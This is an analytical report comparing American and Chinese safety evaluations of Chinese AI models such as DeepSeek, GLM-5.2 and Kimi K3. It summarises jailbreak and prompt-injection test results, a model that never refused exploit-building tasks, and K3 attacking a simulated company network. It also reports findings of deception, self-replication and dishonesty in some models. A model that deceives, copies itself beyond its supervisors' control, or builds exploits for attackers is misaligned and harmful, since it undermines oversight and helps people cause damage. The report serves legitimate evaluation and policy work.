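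Hartford complains, rightly, that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. The score measures only how often a model repeats Beijing's misleading claims, so a model that repeated misleading White House claims but avoided Beijing's would score zero. CAISI's figures support the conclusion that DeepSeek repeats Party claims more often than GPT-5 does, but they can't show that GPT-5 is neutral.

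In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate economic and security policies, randomly varying whether the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported each one. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policy substantially lower if China or Russia supported it. DeepSeek mostly did not, but it also marked down policies supported by China or Russia when asked for a short justification along with the rating. The justifications often treated Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese support as a sign of surveillance or a security risk.

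*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces such preferences to the stage after pretraining, when developers shape how a model answers. The Western models it tested leaned against China, while the Chinese models varied widely in their preferences. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China over the United States and Japan. Baichuan 2, from another Chinese company, favoured China over Venezuela and Indonesia but not, on average, over Western countries. These models are old, and their successors may behave differently.

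*PowerBench* (2026) tested whether 24 models would help one party gain power at another's expense. The models protected American targets least, but they also refused more requests when the user or the target came from China or one of its allies. The bias ran in the same direction in American and Chinese models, although the researchers had expected it to depend on where the developer was based.

Chinese models may have absorbed American values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two large surveys of moral and social attitudes, and all 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese made only a slight difference.

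The developer's country seems to matter more when the questions concern Beijing's official positions. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found that 15 took different positions in different languages. The Chinese models did worst, either refusing to answer or repeating the Party's line, but several Western models also did worse in Chinese than in English. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and is hardly neutral on this question, but the result is unsurprising because Chinese developers have to satisfy their regulator on such subjects.

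None of these studies did quite what Hartford asked for, which would be to repeat CAISI's test with a second list of misleading claims from the American government. CAISI could do this with few resources. DeepSeek's false statements would still be false, but the results would show whether the American models are suitable as a neutral baseline.

### GLM-5.2 refused threats but not exploit work

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 was more even-handed than the DeepSeek announcement, and its verdict on the model's security and safeguards was "mixed". GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and used whichever worked best on each model. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than the other open-weight models against a program that keeps generating new attacks, though not as long as the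 American closed models. That test covered only one malicious task, so it is weak evidence of how GLM-5.2 would handle others.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the testers worded the request. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without stating a malicious purpose.

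Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none out of ten about 6% of the time. The result is worrying even so, because a real attacker has no reason to announce a criminal purpose. But a good model wouldn't necessarily refuse all such work, since security teams write attacks to test their own systems. According to Forrester, the investigators who turned to GLM-5.2 after the attack on Hugging Face worked through more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

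GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models did. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count against a model as much as a dangerous one.

### Kimi K3 tried but mostly failed

In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reports. The test gives credit for intermediate steps, such as making a program crash, so K3 earned points without gaining full control of any target. The leading American models gained full control in about half of the 41 tasks.

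The two best American models completed the network attack in six and seven of ten attempts, while K3 completed it in one. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. A well-protected company would be a harder target, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open.

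K3's lack of skill is only temporarily reassuring, because the next model will probably be more capable. Its tendency to try is a more lasting problem, unless Moonshot changes how it trains its models.

### Filters on and filters off

CAISI set up the American and Chinese models differently in its tests of GLM-5.2:

| Type of test | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
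| Capability | Trained refusals on, developer's filters off | Trained refusals on, no filters |
| Hijacking and safeguards | Trained refusals on, developer's filters on | Trained refusals on, no filters |

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, so its tests did not include any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek add to their own services. It warned that tests through the developers' services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

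This set-up is the right way to find out what a criminal can get, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 faces no filters. If anything, the test made GLM-5.2 look safer than it is, because CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place. A joint investigation published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a later Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars of computing time. The same weakness affects gpt-oss and every other open-weight model.

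These results can't show how much of the American advantage comes from better training rather than from filters. CAISI could have separated the two by measuring refusals in the unfiltered American models it already had access to for the capability tests. It could also have included an American open-weight model in the safeguard tests, to check whether GLM-5.2's weaknesses have anything to do with China.

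For a company that wants to run GLM-5.2 itself, the results describe the model before the company adds any protections. Hartford sensibly advises using a second model to screen requests and answers. Customers of Z.ai's own service need a separate test, because that service may have filters that CAISI did not examine.

For DeepSeek, the missing filters probably don't explain much. The research group FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official paid interface, where any company filters would have been active. *Security Stress Test* reports success rates of 98% to 100% with each of three methods. American hostility can't explain the gaps that a Chinese safety group also found in DeepSeek's latest model in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), which reports that group's findings, describes the model as better guarded than earlier versions.

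The test setup for Kimi K3 is less clear. The agencies tested it before Moonshot published the weights, and said that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited which tests they could run. They did not say whether any of Moonshot's filters were active. Either the filters were active and didn't work, or the result describes only the model without filters, which is what people got when Moonshot released the weights.

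The capability tests can mislead in the opposite direction, because the public can't use the American models with their filters off. An ordinary criminal might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request, so K3's low score doesn't show that it adds little risk.

The reassuring part of the July results was also soon outdated. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September 2026 report in which an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That developer competes with Z.ai, but its finding is specific enough for others to test. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in the autumn.

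## What Chinese evaluators find

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and CAICT have published enough results to compare with those of CAISI and other foreign testers. The Shanghai laboratory is state-funded and has no obvious reason to make DeepSeek's models look worse than Anthropic's.

The Shanghai laboratory lives largely on public research money. CAICT is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also promotes the companies CAICT tests. Concordia AI is a private organisation that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call an "independent social enterprise". (Brian Tse is its chief executive.)

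| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Concordia AI | CAICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | July 2025 | Regular reports, starting with the third quarter of 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models | 18: nine American, eight Chinese, one French | Models from 15 developers worldwide | 15 Chinese coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai, two from DeepSeek |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, collusion | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Faulty code and misuse for cyberattacks |
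| Verdict | Green, yellow or red zone | A numerical Risk Index | Controllable, low, medium or high risk |

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the yellow and red lines from the framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia. A developer can release a green model as usual but should keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and the developer must stop developing or deploying a red one. The laboratory sets the lines by considering where someone would use the model, who might misuse it and what capabilities it would need.

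None of the 18 models reached the red zone. All stayed green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, while most were yellow for persuasion. Some reasoning models were yellow for deception or self-replication (copying themselves to another machine without supervision). The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. The summary groups models by type, not by country, and the laboratory tested reasoning models from both China and the United States.

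The Chinese laboratory also measured general ability. Its tests differed from CAISI's, but like CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, they showed a Chinese model matching an American one in mathematics and trailing it in work as an agent. DeepSeek's R1-0528 tied with OpenAI's o4-mini at 86.7% on the AIME mathematics competition. On GAIA, which tests whether a model can browse the web, handle files and combine several steps, R1-0528 scored 50.3% and o4-mini scored 61.2%. No other Chinese model scored above 34% on GAIA.

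### Refusals and jailbreaks

Concordia's Risk Index combines a model's capability score with its safety score, so a model's risk rating rises if its abilities grow and its safeguards do not. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of its first report, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. They were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, a test that uses 31 kinds of jailbreak. A fifth of all models scored below 60.

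This supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than the American models it tested. It also shows a weakness in how CAISI presented that finding, because all of those American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are the exceptions in Concordia's data. Models from Google and xAI, which are also American, did not consistently reach the same standard. The evidence strongly supports the claim that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are harder to jailbreak, but not that American models in general are.

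Concordia also tracked developers over time, which a single government test can't do, and found that trends differed among developers within both China and the United States. In the year to autumn 2025, the risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose at first and then fell. Since new models rarely become less capable, the fall probably reflects better safeguards. Over the same period, biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok.

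The improvement seems to have continued. In May 2026 Concordia AI announced in the headline of its summary of its first-quarter report that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The result on misuse agrees with UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

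The Chinese and foreign results are most alike in biology. In Concordia's first report, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of requests in SOSBench-Bio, a set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. The virology results in the Future of Life Institute's index were similarly poor, for Google's Gemini as well as the Chinese models.

Concordia differs from many foreign critics on open-weight models. It found them about as safe as closed models overall, and notably worse only in biology. This finding applies to the models as released, before anyone alters the weights.

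### Two verdicts on hacking

CAICT's tests of coding models are the closest Chinese equivalent to CAISI's work on cyber misuse. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China reports that when testers without expertise asked for attack code in plain words, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the output could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted fewer than 40% of more advanced attempts to trick them, and 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

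A year later, GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten exploit tasks. The two agencies used different tasks on different models, so their percentages can't be compared. But CAICT, an arm of the Chinese government, had already concluded that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against this kind of misuse. Its results show that the weakness is real, but they don't show that it is unique to Chinese models, because CAICT tested no American ones.

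The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT seem to contradict each other mainly because they measured different things. In the same month, the Shanghai laboratory found that no model had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks, though both had tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shanghai put models in a sandbox with hacking tools and internet access, and tested whether they could solve professional-level puzzles or develop an attack on their own. CAICT tested what a model would produce for someone who wanted malicious code. A model may be too weak to break into a company by itself and still give a beginner usable malware.

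The Shanghai laboratory's choice of models also made a reassuring result more likely. Ten of the 18 had 72 billion parameters or fewer, making them at most about a tenth the size of DeepSeek's. The laboratory tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4 but not the stronger Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its finding that no model crossed the line therefore did not cover the most capable models available at the time.

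The Shanghai laboratory built PACEbench with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The test is more realistic than UK AISI's simulated company network in that it includes real defences, such as web application firewalls. The researchers tested seven models, none of which got past these defences, and concluded in late 2025 that AI did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

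That conclusion soon looked too reassuring, because in 2026 AI models broke into real companies' systems. Concordia had already recorded rapid gains in hacking skills. In one year, the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws had risen from 55.4 to 91.7, and the best score on CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles that Shanghai also used, from 25 to 40.

### Disagreement about loss of control

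Chinese evaluators disagree about how urgent it is to prepare for AI that escapes human control. CAICT ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority, based on a harm's severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it. Loss of control scores very high on severity but low on likelihood and maturity. CAICT gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries because they are common, even though it considers them less severe.

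The scheme partly counts the same thing twice, because an immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon. A severe but distant danger therefore loses points for both immaturity and low near-term likelihood. Someone who gave severity more weight could accept all of CAICT's estimates and still rank loss of control near the top. CAICT does recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

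The Shanghai laboratory gives the subject far more attention. Three of its seven areas are deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) kept all three but dropped biology and chemistry, where the first report had been least reassuring. CAICT's report of November 2025 did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse either, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed the danger.

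Concordia treats loss of control as one of its four main risks and found it growing fastest. The highest Risk Index for loss of control rose by 50% in the year to autumn 2025, compared with 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. Concordia uses honesty scores as an early warning, because a model that misstates its own beliefs may also mislead people about its abilities or plans. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK, a test of honesty, and 30% scored below 50.

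The stagnation that Concordia reported in early 2026 therefore applies to the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is consistent with this, since no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, though it credits Anthropic with "solid evaluations" of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers.

In July 2026 Concordia launched version 2.0 of its monitoring platform. The next month it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. This change is much larger than any in the first report, and some of it may come from the new version if Concordia changed its tests or formula. CAISI's change of tests between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 caused a similar problem. The platform covers developers worldwide, so the announcement isn't evidence that Chinese models in particular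 had become more dangerous.

CAICT's ranking may no longer reflect the views of China's leadership. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and that the article doesn't call for slowing down. Still, its publication in a Party journal makes it hard to maintain that fear of losing control of AI is a distinctively Western concern.

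### How independent the agreement is

The Chinese results would be more convincing if the evaluators had borrowed less from abroad. The Shanghai laboratory ran its agent tests on Inspect, the British institute's software. Most of the tests Concordia names in its summary are American. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out in *ChinAI #343* that a CAICT report cites German research on jailbreaks, an international list of security flaws and Stanford's AI Index.

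The people involved also overlap. Tse sat on the steering committee of Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on AI safety research, with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models in Beijing and found widespread weaknesses. Yi Zeng, a co-author, also helped grade companies for the Future of Life Institute.

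The Chinese evaluators are also not independent of one another. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia share a framework. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety group at TC260, and a CAICT official is one of its vice-chairs.

The Chinese results are a good defence against the charge that Western testers run fair tests unfairly, by installing Chinese models sloppily or reading their answers harshly, because different people ran the models and had no motive to favour Claude. Agreement on the same tests doesn't rebut the charge that those tests measure Western concerns. CAICT's coding assessment helps more with that second charge, because it follows CAICT's own risk categories and still finds weak safeguards against misuse.

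### What a Chinese safety rating leaves out

CAICT acknowledges that Chinese evaluations focus on whether a model complies with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus on frontier risks and malicious intent. This can make a Chinese "safety" result hard to interpret. ChinAI reports that CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and found "sensitive categories" in 6% of cases, which they called a new type of content security risk. A reader can't judge how serious that is without knowing whether the reasoning was about making a bomb or about a political protest.

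What CAICT tests has also varied a lot. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but the results it published during 2025 covered only coding and hallucination (invented facts). Version 2.0, from February 2026, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. AI Safety in China notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these. CAICT's first results of 2026 were for agents that run on a user's own device. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

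Companies register for CAICT's assessments and receive certificates, and CAICT works with an industry alliance to recruit them. Certificates are useful in advertising, so companies have a reason to enter the tests they expect to pass, and CAICT has a reason not to deter them.

CAICT's practice of withholding names makes the problem worse, because a company choosing a coding model can't tell which two are high-risk and avoid them. The totals still show that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were rated medium or high risk, since only four of the 15 models were rated below medium.

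Anonymity protects national champions from embarrassment, but evaluators can criticize them by name. Concordia named Tencent's Hunyuan as a growing biological risk and ranked two American model families as the safest, and People's Daily still covered the platform. Three of the eight people who wrote Concordia's November 2026 framework for open-weight models work at Z.ai. Helping a developer write its risk procedures may do more good than grading it from outside, but it makes Concordia a less independent judge of Z.ai's next model.
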